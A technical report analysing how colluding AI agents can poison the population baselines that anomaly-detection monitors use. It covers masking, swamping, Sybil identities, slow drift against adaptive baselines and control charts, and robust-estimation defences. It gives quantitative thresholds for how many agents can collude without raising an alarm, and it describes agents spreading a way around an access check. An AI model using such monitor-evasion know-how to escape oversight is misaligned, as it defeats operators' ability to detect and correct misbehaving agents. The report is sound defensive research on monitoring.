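# Protecting population-based anomaly detection of AI agents from coordinated baseline poisoning

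## How a group of agents can shift the norm it is judged by

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening files, calling other software, sending messages and running code. An operator with hundreds of agents cannot watch each one, so monitoring software reads their logs instead. One common way to find a misbehaving agent is anomaly detection, which looks for behaviour that departs from the norm. In population-based anomaly detection, the monitor estimates typical behaviour from many agents. This estimate is called the population baseline, and the monitor raises an alarm about any agent whose behaviour is far from it.

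The method needs no list of forbidden acts, so it can catch misconduct that nobody foresaw. But it requires that most of the agents used to estimate the baseline behave well, and that the bad ones misbehave separately. If many agents shift together, the norm shifts with them. Baseline poisoning means changing the behaviour from which the monitor estimates its baseline, so that harmful behaviour counts as normal. The agents that shift together form a colluding group, whether they follow an instruction, reach an agreement or just imitate one another. The colluding fraction, ε, is their share of the agents used to estimate the baseline.

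### From a log to an alarm

The monitor starts from a record of each agent's actions, including the time and the identity the agent acted under. Software turns this record into numbers, called features, such as outside files read per hour or failed logins per day. This step discards a lot of information. For example, if one agent reads thirty files an hour to answer a customer and another reads thirty an hour to copy a database, both have the same value for that feature.

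Next, the monitor needs a peer group, the subset of agents whose behaviour serves as the baseline for one agent. The obvious choice is agents with the same role, but the monitor can instead group agents by behaviour. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) grouped computer users by their login patterns, then looked for users who departed from their group. *Plastic card fraud detection using peer group analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2008) had earlier looked for fraud by comparing each card account with accounts that had behaved similarly in the past. However, grouping by behaviour may put agents that misbehave in the same way into a group of their own, where each of them is typical.

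For each feature the monitor then estimates a centre and a spread. The classical pair is the mean and the standard deviation, and the score of an agent is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. A more cautious pair is the median (the middle value) and the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance from the median. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) gives this form for a user u, a metric m such as the number of applications opened, and a peer group G(u):

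$$z_m(u) = \frac{m(u) - \mathrm{med}_{v \in G(u)}\, m(v)}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}_{v \in G(u)}\, m(v) + c}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The small constant c prevents division by zero when the peers show no spread.

Finally, operators have good reason to set the alarm threshold high. If honest readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so a monitor that scores 100 agents every hour would raise six or seven false alarms a day at that threshold. At 2.5 standard deviations, the cut-off Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) use in their examples in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, it would raise about thirty. Activity counts also tend to have heavier tails than a bell curve, which leads to more false alarms. Hawryluk and colleagues point out that security analysts already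 face more alerts than they can comfortably handle, many of them false. But a high threshold also lets agents deviate further from the norm without being flagged.

### An agent's own past, and written rules

A monitor can compare an agent with other agents, with its own past behavior, or with both. *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection*, a textbook chapter, describes the same options for bank customers, who can be compared with the average customer at one moment, with their own average over a period, or with a mixture of the two. A baseline built from an agent's own past is hard for other agents to influence, but it contains little data when the agent is new. It also misses behavior that has been unusual from the start. If an agent has copied customer records every day since its launch, the copying matches its history, and only a comparison with its peers can reveal that it is unusual.

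A written rule, such as "no more than 20 outside files an hour", stays the same when agents change their behaviour. But somebody has to think of it beforehand, and a limit that suits one kind of agent will be wrong for another.

Population baselines also adjust to legitimate changes that agents share. At the end of a quarter, every accounting agent may read three times as many files. A monitor that compares the agents with one another correctly raises no alarm, while a written limit would produce one for each agent. But the same comparison also misses harmful behavior that the whole fleet adopts together, because the counts alone don't distinguish it from a busy quarter-end.

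The timing of the monitor's estimate also matters. A fixed baseline is estimated once, from a chosen period or sample, while an adaptive baseline is updated from recent behaviour. An adaptive baseline therefore adjusts to new work, but also to new misconduct.

### What Google's and Amazon's monitors compare with

Google's product for agents, Agent Anomaly Detection, was in private preview in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). It reads logs and traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions, a second layer reasons about the flagged sessions, and a third examines individual tool calls. A group that looks ordinary to the first layer might therefore never reach the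 second, which is the one that can reason about what the agents were doing.

Google Cloud does not state whether that first pass judges what is ordinary from the agent's own past behaviour, the customer's other agents or some wider sample. It also does not describe how the service protects its baseline from the agents it monitors. The settings in Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . agentAnomalyDetectionScopes* let a customer choose the log stores and enrol new agents automatically, but they include no setting for the baseline.

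GuardDuty, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps a baseline of AI model use for each identity (the login under which a person or program acts) and another for the customer's whole account. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists features that include which model the identity called, from which network address, and how much text went in and out. The account-level baseline pools many identities, so it is a population baseline in the sense used here. It is also adaptive, as AWS's *Finding details* describes continual learning from activity in the account. GuardDuty distinguishes what is unusual for the user from what is unusual for the account.

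AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* explains that GuardDuty sets up its own channel for log data, and that the account owner cannot change which events it collects. This stops someone from cutting off the logs, but it has no effect on what the agents do while they are being logged. AWS does not describe any defence of the baseline against identities that change their behaviour together.

AWS tends to recommend individual baselines to customers who build their own monitoring. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends one baseline per agent, using metrics that suit the agent's type, such as outbound emails for a support agent or commands executed for a coding agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* adds baselines for whole workflows, covering message rates and which agents talk to which. Both guides say to collect the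 baseline during "normal operation", but neither includes a test that the period was clean.

Both guides use CloudWatch, Amazon's metrics service. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, it compares a metric with up to two weeks of that metric's own past and retrains as the values change. An operator can manually exclude a period from training, which helps if the operator already knows that the period was bad. AWS's *Agentic security* argues for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve" because static rules cannot keep up. That is a fair criticism of static rules, but it leaves open who gets to change the baseline.

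### A fleet of 100 agents

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents with the same job, honest agents read about 10 outside files an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. The monitor raises an alarm when an agent's rate is 3 standard deviations from the mean.

One agent starts reading 30 files an hour. This raises the fleet's mean to 10.2 and its standard deviation to 2.8. The agent's score is (30 − 10.2) / 2.8, or about 7, so the monitor flags it.

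If ten agents each read exactly 30 files an hour, the mean rises to 12 and the standard deviation more than triples, to 6.3. Each of the ten then scores (30 − 12) / 6.3, or about 2.9, which raises no alarm even though each does exactly what the lone agent did. Including these ten in the baseline raises the alarm threshold from 16 files an hour, its level in a clean fleet, to almost 31.

Making the behaviour more extreme does not make it easier to detect. If the ten read 300 files an hour, they still score just under 3, because the standard deviation grows with their distance from everyone else. Chamness and Traylor (2016) proved in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* that the score always has an upper limit, which by their formula is 2.985 for ten outliers in a hundred. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch the ten but cause those thirty false alarms a day, and a group of thirteen would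 still get through.

The median and the MAD do much better, up to a point. The table shows both methods, assuming honest readings follow a bell curve.

| Agents reading 30 | Mean and standard deviation | Score of those agents | Median and scaled MAD | Score of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 and 2.8 | 7.0 | 10.0 and 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 and 6.3 | 2.9 | 10.3 and 2.3 | 8.6 |
| 41 | 18.2 and 10.0 | 1.2 | 12.1 and 6.1 | just under 3 |
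| 51 | 20.2 and 10.1 | 1.0 | 30 and 0 | 0 |

Ten colluding agents barely change the median, and the monitor flags them easily. With about 41, their scores fall below the threshold, even though honest agents are still the majority. With 51, the median becomes 30 files an hour, so the colluding agents score zero. Because more than half the fleet reads exactly 30, the MAD is also zero, and any agent that reads 10 files an hour gets an enormous score. The monitor raises 49 alarms, all for honest agents. The mean-based monitor flags no agents when 51 collude.

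Statisticians call it masking when deviant agents escape notice because they have shifted or widened the baseline, as the ten did. They call it swamping when the monitor flags honest agents because the baseline has moved away from them, as happened to the 49. Swamping can do more damage than producing useless alerts when containment is automatic. The AWS guide on containment recommends automatically revoking an anomalous agent's credentials within minutes. In the fleet with 51 colluding agents, a median-based monitor that followed this recommendation would shut down the 49 honest agents and leave the colluding ones running.

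Neither effect requires an attacker. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body weight of 28 animal species against their brain weight. Three of the species, about the same share as ten in a hundred, are dinosaurs with huge bodies and small brains. They stretch the classical estimate of normal so far that they fall near its edge and hardly look unusual. A robust estimate identifies all three as outliers.

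The disk drives that Chamness and Traylor studied are closer to a fleet of agents. Their data covered more than 600,000 drives in backup systems, in groups of 14, and the software scored how busy each drive was against the others in its group. No score exceeded 3.474. This was the ceiling again, for one outlier in a group of 14, although the team that supplied the data attributed it to physical constraints. By the same formula, two struggling drives in a group cannot both score above 2.4, and three cannot all reach 1.9. These systems survive two failed drives and lose data with the third, so the highest possible scores fall as the need for a warning grows. A narrow peer group of AI agents matches roles better but has the same weakness, because fewer agents have to shift before they hide one another.

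In this example, the problem disappears if the monitor estimates its baseline from separate data. *GRUBBS TEST*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes an outlier test in which an analyst can replace the spread of the current sample with an independent estimate. If the monitor takes the mean of 10 and the standard deviation of 2 from an earlier, clean sample, every agent at 30 scores 10, however many there are. However, the earlier sample becomes outdated, and someone must know that it was clean.

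### Numbers, time and influence

A group can move an adaptive population baseline by numbers, by patience or by example.

In the 100-agent fleet, the ten agents shift the norm through their number, and they need not have ten different owners. A principal is the person or organisation that owns or answers for an agent. A single principal may present several identities as if they were independent, and each of these is a Sybil identity. The principal can register fake agents that exist only to be counted, or run copies of a real one. An intruder can also capture other people's agents, for instance by planting instructions in text the agents will read. The monitor counts each identity as an independent observation of what is normal. Separate theorems address how much can still be guaranteed when identities take almost no effort to create.

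Any baseline that keeps updating is vulnerable to gradual manipulation, including one built from an agent's own past behavior. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, illustrates this with a toy detector that adjusts its own threshold. The attacker sends data that lean to one side but stay within the accepted range, so no single step looks odd. The threshold shifts in that direction until a real attack falls within the limits. Whether this works in practice, and how long it takes, depends on the update rule.

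Influence differs from the other two methods because honest agents help shift the norm. Agents may read shared notes, reuse one another's results and take instructions from other agents. If five colluding agents find a shortcut around an access check and write it down where others will read it, and forty honest agents adopt it, then forty-five agents behave the same way without any fake identities. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may also react alike to the same text, so a hundred of them can provide far fewer than a hundred independent examples of normal behavior. A monitor can't treat every joint shift as suspect, since a software update or a new tool also changes how many agents behave at once.

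Designers of reputation systems already knew a form of this problem. A reputation system computes a public score for each participant from what other participants report, like a seller's star rating in an online marketplace. In these systems, collusion means that participants whom the system treats as independent secretly act together, for example by praising one another's goods. Marketplaces met the problem early because anyone could open an account and a good score was worth money. A seller could open ten accounts and use them to post good reviews of their own goods.

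Fake majorities were less of a threat to monitors of office logins and bank cards, because an employer had hired each employee and a bank had checked each cardholder. AI agents are more like marketplace accounts, since an operator can start a hundred of them in minutes, but they are harder to defend against. An investigator can check a false rating against the sale, whereas an agent can shift a behavioural baseline just by acting, without making any claim that could be checked. The monitor counts its actions as evidence of what agents normally do.

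## Theory: how large a colluding group an estimate can withstand

In the hypothetical fleet, ten agents out of a hundred escaped an alarm set at 3 standard deviations because their own values inflated the standard deviation. The same calculation shows, for any threshold, how large a colluding group must be to escape a monitor that uses the mean.

Suppose that a fraction ε of the agents all sit at one value, a distance D above the honest agents, and that the honest agents are all identical. The mean then lies εD above the honest value, and the standard deviation is D√(ε(1−ε)). Each colluding agent is (1−ε)D above the mean, so its score is

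$$z = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)D}{D\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The distance D cancels out, which is why reading 300 files an hour was hardly more visible than reading 30. An alarm at k standard deviations goes off only if this score exceeds k, so the group raises no alarm if ε is at least 1/(1+k²). That limit is 20% of the agents for k = 2, 10% for k = 3 and about 4% for k = 5.

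This limit matters even when the colluding agents behave differently from one another. In any population, at most 1/(1+k²) of the members can lie k standard deviations or more above the mean. If a larger group spreads out, the monitor may flag some of its members but never all.

In the 100-agent fleet, a threshold of 2 would produce about 110 false alarms a day. A threshold of 5 would produce almost none, but it would let four colluding agents hide one another.

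These percentages are also the best case for the defender, because honest agents vary, which increases the standard deviation. If the colluding group is D times the honest agents' standard deviation away from the honest mean, the limit falls to (1 − k²/D²)/(1 + k²). With a threshold of k = 3 and D = 5, the limit is 6.4% instead of 10%.

A larger peer group helps against a fixed number of colluding agents because it raises the maximum outlier score they can all reach. It doesn't help if the colluders remain a fixed share of the group, because that maximum then stays roughly the same. By the formula of Chamness and Traylor, five outliers can all reach a score of 4 only in a group of at least 86. Their worked example gives 55, but the formula allows a score of only 3.1 at that size.

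### How far the median and the MAD move

The breakdown point is the smallest colluding fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one agent with an extreme enough reading can move the mean anywhere. For the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) it is 50%. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, has a breakdown point of only 25%.

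But a median-based monitor missed 41 colluding agents out of 100, well short of one half. The breakdown point only marks where the error becomes unlimited. The maximum bias, which is the largest error that a given colluding fraction can cause, is more informative. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, remark that statisticians usually neglect it because it is hard to derive. But the derivation is short for the median of a bell curve.

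The median has half of all agents below it. If the colluding agents all sit far above the honest ones, that lower half consists entirely of honest agents. The honest agents are a fraction 1−ε of the total, so the median lies at the point m where (1−ε)Φ(m) = 1/2. Here Φ(m) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. Hence

$$\Phi(m) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At ε = 20%, the median moves to the honest agents' 62.5th percentile, 0.32 standard deviations above their true centre. At 40%, it moves to the 83rd percentile, 0.97 standard deviations above it. Moving the colluding agents further out has no effect, because the median depends only on how many there are.

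Simulations in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) match this closely. With 20% of readings contaminated, the median was off by 0.315 standard deviations in samples of 25 and by 0.318 in samples of 400, so more data does not reduce the error. A more sophisticated estimate of the centre would not do better in the worst case either. Adrover and Ruiz credit Peter Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any equivariant estimate, meaning one that rises by 5 when every reading rises by 5.

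The MAD also widens, for two reasons. First, when the colluding agents are far away, the half of all agents closest to the median must all be honest. With 40% colluding, the MAD therefore has to cover five-sixths of the honest agents instead of half. Second, the MAD measures distance from a median that has already moved off-centre. The table shows the combined effect when honest agents follow a bell curve and all colluding agents are far out on one side, calculated from Klooster and Nielsen's formulas. The last column gives the actual position of an alarm set at "3", in honest standard deviations above the honest mean.

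| Colluding fraction | Highest possible score with mean and standard deviation | Shift of the median | Widening of the MAD | True position of an alarm at 3 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.14 | 1.15 times | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.38 times | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.57 | 1.84 times | 6.1 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.97 | 2.88 times | 9.6 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 1.34 | 3.96 times | 13.2 |

When colluding agents make up no more than about 20% of the fleet, a median-based monitor is only somewhat less sensitive than it would be in a clean fleet. At 40%, it misses almost any anomaly smaller than 10 standard deviations, whether or not the anomalous agent belongs to the group. In the example fleet, it would also miss a lone agent that read 25 files an hour.

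Some estimators do better when the colluding agents' readings are clearly separate from the honest ones. Least trimmed squares finds the tightest cluster of a preset size and uses only that cluster's mean and spread. In Klooster and Nielsen's simulations with 20% contamination and 400 normally distributed readings, its error was 0.002 or less. However, those simulations put every outlier beyond the most extreme honest reading. If the colluding agents' readings overlap with the honest range, no gap separates the two groups. The user must also choose or estimate the size of the honest cluster.

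### Why the limit is one half

Suppose that 50 agents read about 10 files an hour and 50 read about 30, and either half could be the honest one. A rule that treats all agents alike receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same answer, which is off by at least 10 in one of them. This error grows without bound as the two halves move further apart. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use this symmetry to explain why estimation looks impossible once half the data is fake. The one-half threshold applies to each peer group separately, so five colluding agents are enough to defeat the estimate in a group of ten.

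The argument depends on computing the norm from the same agents it is used to judge. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that the best breakdown point for equivariant estimators is one half, while an estimator that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. A written limit of 20 files an hour is such a constant estimator.

### Many features at once

A real monitor records many features per agent, and small errors in each add up. Suppose it takes the median of each of d features separately, with each feature scaled so that honest agents have a standard deviation of 1. A colluding group can shift each median by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so by Pythagoras the total error is roughly proportional to ε√d. At ε = 10%, each median moves by at most 0.14, which is harmless, but the combined shift can reach 1.4 over 100 features and 4.4 over 1,000.

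Removing the most distant agents first does not solve this, because a colluding agent can be no farther from the centre than an honest one. Each honest agent deviates a little on every feature, so its total distance from the centre is typically about √d for d features, or 10 for 100 features. Colluding agents differ in that they all deviate in the same direction, whereas the deviations of honest agents mostly cancel.

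*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes how to find such a "conspiracy" of outliers. If a fraction ε of the agents moves the mean by δ in some direction, those agents must lie, on average, δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. With ε = 10%, moving the mean by one standard deviation adds 10 to a variance that should be 1, which is easy to detect. Moving it by a tenth of a standard deviation adds only 0.1.

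The filtering method uses this fact repeatedly. It first finds the direction in which the agents vary most. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest agents would produce, the mean must be close to the truth, and the method returns it. Otherwise, the method removes or down-weights agents that lie unusually far out in that direction, then starts again. It removes some honest agents, but it can ensure that it removes more bad agents than honest ones.

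The estimate's accuracy depends on how the honest agents' data are distributed. In the table, O(ε) means at most a constant times ε, and the numbers omit that constant. Each error is the distance between the estimated and true means, measured across all features together.

| Assumption about honest agents | Error | Error at ε = 10% | Agents needed, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, same known spread in every direction | O(ε) | 0.10 | d/ε² |
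| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's, same known spread | O(ε√log(1/ε)) | 0.15 | d/ε² |
| Standard deviation at most σ in every direction | O(σ√ε) | 0.32σ | d/ε, apart from logarithms |

None of these errors grows with the number of features, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. Filtering achieves the second and third. Tukey's median, an older estimator that combines the medians from every direction, achieves the first, but it takes impractically long to compute when there are many features. Its breakdown point is also only 1/3, according to Adrover and Ruiz. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gave an efficient algorithm with the same order of error.

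The requirements in the last column of the table are a serious obstacle for small peer groups. With 50 features and ε = 10%, the first two guarantees require roughly 5,000 agents and the third about 500, ignoring constant factors. A peer group of 100 could be judged on only a handful of features. The third guarantee is the weakest but also the most realistic, because activity counts tend to have heavy tails. As with any joint shift, the excess variance may have an innocent cause.

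### When most of the agents collude

Once half the agents or more collude, an estimator cannot identify the honest norm from the data, but it can narrow the choice. Charikar and colleagues write α for the honest share, so α = 1 − ε. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are honest (α = 0.3) and the other 70 can do anything. The honest norm must describe at least 30 agents, and 100 agents contain at most three separate groups of 30, so only about three clearly different norms are possible.

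List-decodable learning turns this into a method: it returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues prove that, if honest readings have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and there are at least d/α readings in all, the list needs only O(1/α) candidate means. One of them lies within

$$O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right)$$

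of the honest mean. Their intuition is that agents who behave much like honest ones cannot bias the result very far, while agents who pull hard look so different that the algorithm can separate them. The price is a rough answer. At α = 30% the bound is about 2.5σ, again before constants, so it can separate norms that are far apart but not ones that differ slightly.

Choosing from the list requires information from outside the population. In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the analyst also has a few data points known to be honest (a trusted reference, in this report's terms). Choosing among m candidates requires on the order of log m such points, because the chance of picking a wrong candidate shrinks exponentially as the number of trusted points grows. In the fleet with 51 colluding agents, the candidates are 10 and 30 files an hour, so a single agent known to be sound and reading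 9 files an hour would be enough to choose 10.

These results require honest agents to make up at least a share α of the population, and someone must have a realistic value for α in advance. Honest behaviour must also cluster around one norm, though it need not be random or independent, since the main theorem uses only the spread of the honest data. If honest agents do three different jobs, each job has its own norm and a smaller share, so the list grows. If the trusted examples all came from one job, the monitor would select that job's norm and flag honest agents doing the other two. The trusted examples must also come from the same distribution as current honest behaviour. A sample from a quiet month could lead the monitor to reject the correct norm for a busy quarter-end.

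Newer work tries to improve the accuracy. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list makes an arbitrarily small error possible, if honest data follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. For an error of η standard deviations, the list has length

$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\eta^2}\right)\right)$$

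whatever the number of features, and no method can make do with a substantially shorter one. About (log L)/η² trusted points are enough to choose from it. With a quarter of the agents honest and η = 0.5, and constants ignored, that means a list of some 2,200 candidates and about 31 trusted points. Averaging trusted points alone would take about 4,000 of them for 1,000 features.

The advantage disappears when there are few features and the analyst wants high accuracy. For 50 features and η = 0.1, the combined method needs about 19,000 trusted points, while a plain average of trusted data needs about 5,000. The efficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues also requires a number of untrusted readings that grows exponentially with L, far more than any fleet could supply. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle but does not give defenders a usable monitor.

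It may be more practical to choose carefully which agents to check. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies an analyst who picks which data points to verify, instead of receiving trusted ones at random. This choice makes the analyst considerably more powerful at testing whether data follow a given distribution. An operator can often make a similar choice, since investigators can decide which agents to audit. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a cut-off value can be learned from labels supplied by a crowd, even when most of the workers are adversarial and the others make mistakes.

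*SAGE* (October 2026) applied a related idea to poisoned training data for machine-learning models. An earlier defence, De-Pois, assumed that someone had verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 pictures in a common image benchmark. SAGE works with much smaller verified sets by using examples of both clean and poisoned data. It first learns from a separate dataset how to measure similarity, then classifies each unverified item by its resemblance to the verified ones. An agent monitor built this way would need confirmed examples of both sound and colluding behaviour, and an operator who has never caught a colluding group would have no examples of collusion.

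## Theory: slow change against a baseline that keeps updating

A trusted sample of honest behaviour eventually goes out of date, because agents learn from their work and from one another, operators give them new tools, and developers replace the models they run on. If a monitor never updates its baseline, it will eventually flag agents for legitimate work. But updating the baseline gives every agent whose behaviour is used to build it some influence over the next version.

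*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) uses a small simulation to show why the baseline needs updating. Five agents running on the language model GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions from their own memories and asked one another for answers they lacked. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, as they would for the weather or a share price. Agents that never replaced old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance. Agents that did replace them stayed much more accurate, but their behaviour kept changing, so a monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms even though no agent was misbehaving.

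### How far a moving centre can travel

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much influence an attacker gains when a detector updates its baseline. Their detector stores n past readings, each of which may combine many features, and uses their mean as the centre. It accepts new readings within a fixed radius of the centre and flags the rest. Each accepted reading enters the baseline and moves the centre a little, so the region that counts as normal moves too.

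An accepted reading lies at most one radius from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. How these steps add up depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, n grows and each step is smaller than the last. After i hostile readings the centre has moved by at most D radii, where

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If the detector discards one old reading for each new one, n and the largest possible step stay constant, so the limit is D = i/n. The table compares the two limits for a detector that starts with 1,000 readings, in the worst case, where every new reading is hostile.

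| Distance the centre moves, in radii | Hostile readings needed if the detector keeps all data | Hostile readings needed if it keeps only 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 650 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping all data looks much safer, a result that Kloft and Laskov credit to Nelson and Joseph (2006). But new honest behaviour then barely affects the baseline either, which defeats the purpose of updating.

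Changing which reading the detector discards hardly helps. The limit on the centre's movement grows linearly whether the detector drops the oldest reading, drops one at random (on average) or subtracts the equivalent of one reading at the current mean. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that drops the old reading most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the baseline. In their simulations, the distance the centre moved still grew linearly, and it grew faster with more features. With many features, this rule was less secure than subtracting the mean. A larger n slows both the centre's movement under attack and its adaptation to honest change by the same factor.

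The picture improves a great deal when honest readings keep arriving. Suppose a share ν of the new readings is hostile. These push the centre outwards by up to one radius each, while the honest readings pull it back towards its original position, and the pull grows with the distance. The two forces balance where ν = (1 − ν)D, so the average displacement can never exceed

$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

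however long the attack lasts. For ν = 10% the cap is 0.11 radii.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest reading, which Kloft and Laskov themselves call artificial. As the centre moves, some honest readings fall outside the radius, the detector stops learning from them, and the pull weakens. They therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of honest readings, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The cap becomes

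$$D \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

The last column below applies this to the hypothetical fleet, with its centre at 10 files an hour and a radius of 6 (3 standard deviations).

| Hostile share of readings | Cap if the detector accepts all honest readings | Cap if updates stop at 5% false alarms | Alarm threshold in the fleet, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii | 0.11 radii | 16.6 files an hour |
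| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 17.0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 17.9 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 20.5 |

When the monitor used the mean and standard deviation of the current fleet, ten agents in a hundred raised this threshold from 16 to almost 31. Here a tenth of the data raises it only to 17, because this detector never learns from readings it has flagged and its radius stays fixed. A small displacement can still hide misconduct that already looks nearly normal. For 20 kinds of attack on a web server, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic.

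In these caps, ν is the hostile share of the readings, which can differ from the colluding fraction of the agents. If ten colluding agents in a hundred each produce five times as many records as the others, they supply 36% of the data, and the simple cap rises from 0.11 to 0.56 radii. Counting each agent equally solves this, but it makes extra identities more valuable to an attacker. The safeguard on false alarms also needs a trusted reference, because an operator needs readings known to be honest to measure how many honest readings the detector rejects.

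A deeper problem is that Kloft and Laskov assume honest behaviour never changes. Honest readings pull the centre back only if they stay near the old norm. If honest agents imitate the colluding group, or learn from the same misleading notes, the point they pull towards moves with the centre. In the extreme case where honest behaviour follows the centre completely, the same equations give no limit on how far the centre can move, and it moves by up to ν/n radii with every new reading. Fleets of agents that learn from one another fit this case better than web traffic does.

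### From agents' answers to a control chart

Helm and colleagues study a population in which honest agents learn from what other agents tell them. They monitor it with a control chart, a tool from factory quality control that plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves a set range. The basic version, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, tests each reading separately.

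To get a single measurement for a whole population, the monitor asks every agent the same questions at each time step. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The monitor then calculates how much any two agents' answers differ, and how much each agent's answers differ from its own at other times. From these differences it draws a map on which agents that answer alike lie close together. It compares the positions of all the agents at each time step with their positions at every other, and arranges the time steps along a line so that similar states of the population lie close together. Each time step's position on this line, S, is the measurement on the chart. An alarm therefore means that the population has changed, and someone still has to find out which agents changed it.

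The monitor takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of S over a reference window, and raises an alarm when

$$|S_t - \mu_t| > k\,\sigma_t$$

A fixed baseline uses an initial period as its window, while an adaptive baseline uses the last w time steps. In the five-agent simulation, an adaptive chart with a window of 200 steps largely avoided the false alarms that the fixed chart produced.

These results come from retrospective analysis, in which the software positioned every time step using the complete record, including later steps. A live monitor would have to anchor its map to a reference period, and Helm and colleagues point out that an adversary active during that period would influence the map.

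### Why a lasting shift disappears from view

Suppose the population's measurement jumps by some amount and stays there. At first the chart compares new readings with old ones, and the jump stands out. After w steps, the window contains only readings from after the jump. The mean has then moved by the full amount, the standard deviation is back to its usual size, and the difference between the current reading and the mean looks as it did before the jump. Helm and colleagues prove that from then on the probability of an alarm equals the ordinary false-alarm rate, if readings are independent and the jump changes only their average.

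A large jump actually stops raising alarms much sooner, because the mixture of old and new readings inflates the window's standard deviation. The formula for a colluding fraction applies here with time steps in place of agents. If a fraction p of the window comes after the jump, the latest reading scores about √((1−p)/p). At k = 3, the alarms stop once a tenth of the window comes after the jump, which takes about 20 steps in a window of 200. Helm and colleagues' approximation for this period treats the standard deviation as unchanged, so it overestimates how long the chart stays sensitive. Keeping flagged readings out of the window until somebody has explained them would prevent the inflation, but would give up the automatic adaptation.

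Gradual change is harder to catch because the window may never contain enough of it to trigger an alarm. Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough group of misbehaving agents can shift the population by any amount up to a ceiling that depends on the system, while keeping the alarm rate as close as they like to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The lasting effect depends on the total number of misleading answers, whereas the chart reacts only to change within one window.

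The assumptions are strong. Under normal conditions, the measurements must be independent and follow the same distribution, with few extreme values. The average shift must be proportional to the number of misleading answers and become more predictable as more agents take part. The effect on the chart at each step must also shrink as misleading answers become rarer. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails even in their own simulations, and that they have not derived the conditions on misleading answers from agents' behavior. They expect the result to still hold if the measurements are somewhat dependent.

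From this they draw a trade-off between learning and security. A monitor should raise no extra alarms when agents learn from real changes in their environment, and it should detect drift caused by an adversary. They state formally that adaptive control charts achieve the first aim but not the second, while fixed charts do the opposite. They prove only the two failures. The claim that adaptive charts tolerate honest learning rests on simulation and holds only for slow learning, since a sudden honest change, such as a new model, sets off an adaptive chart too. The claim that fixed charts detect adversarial drift is too strong, because a drift that stays well inside the limits may go unnoticed for a long time.

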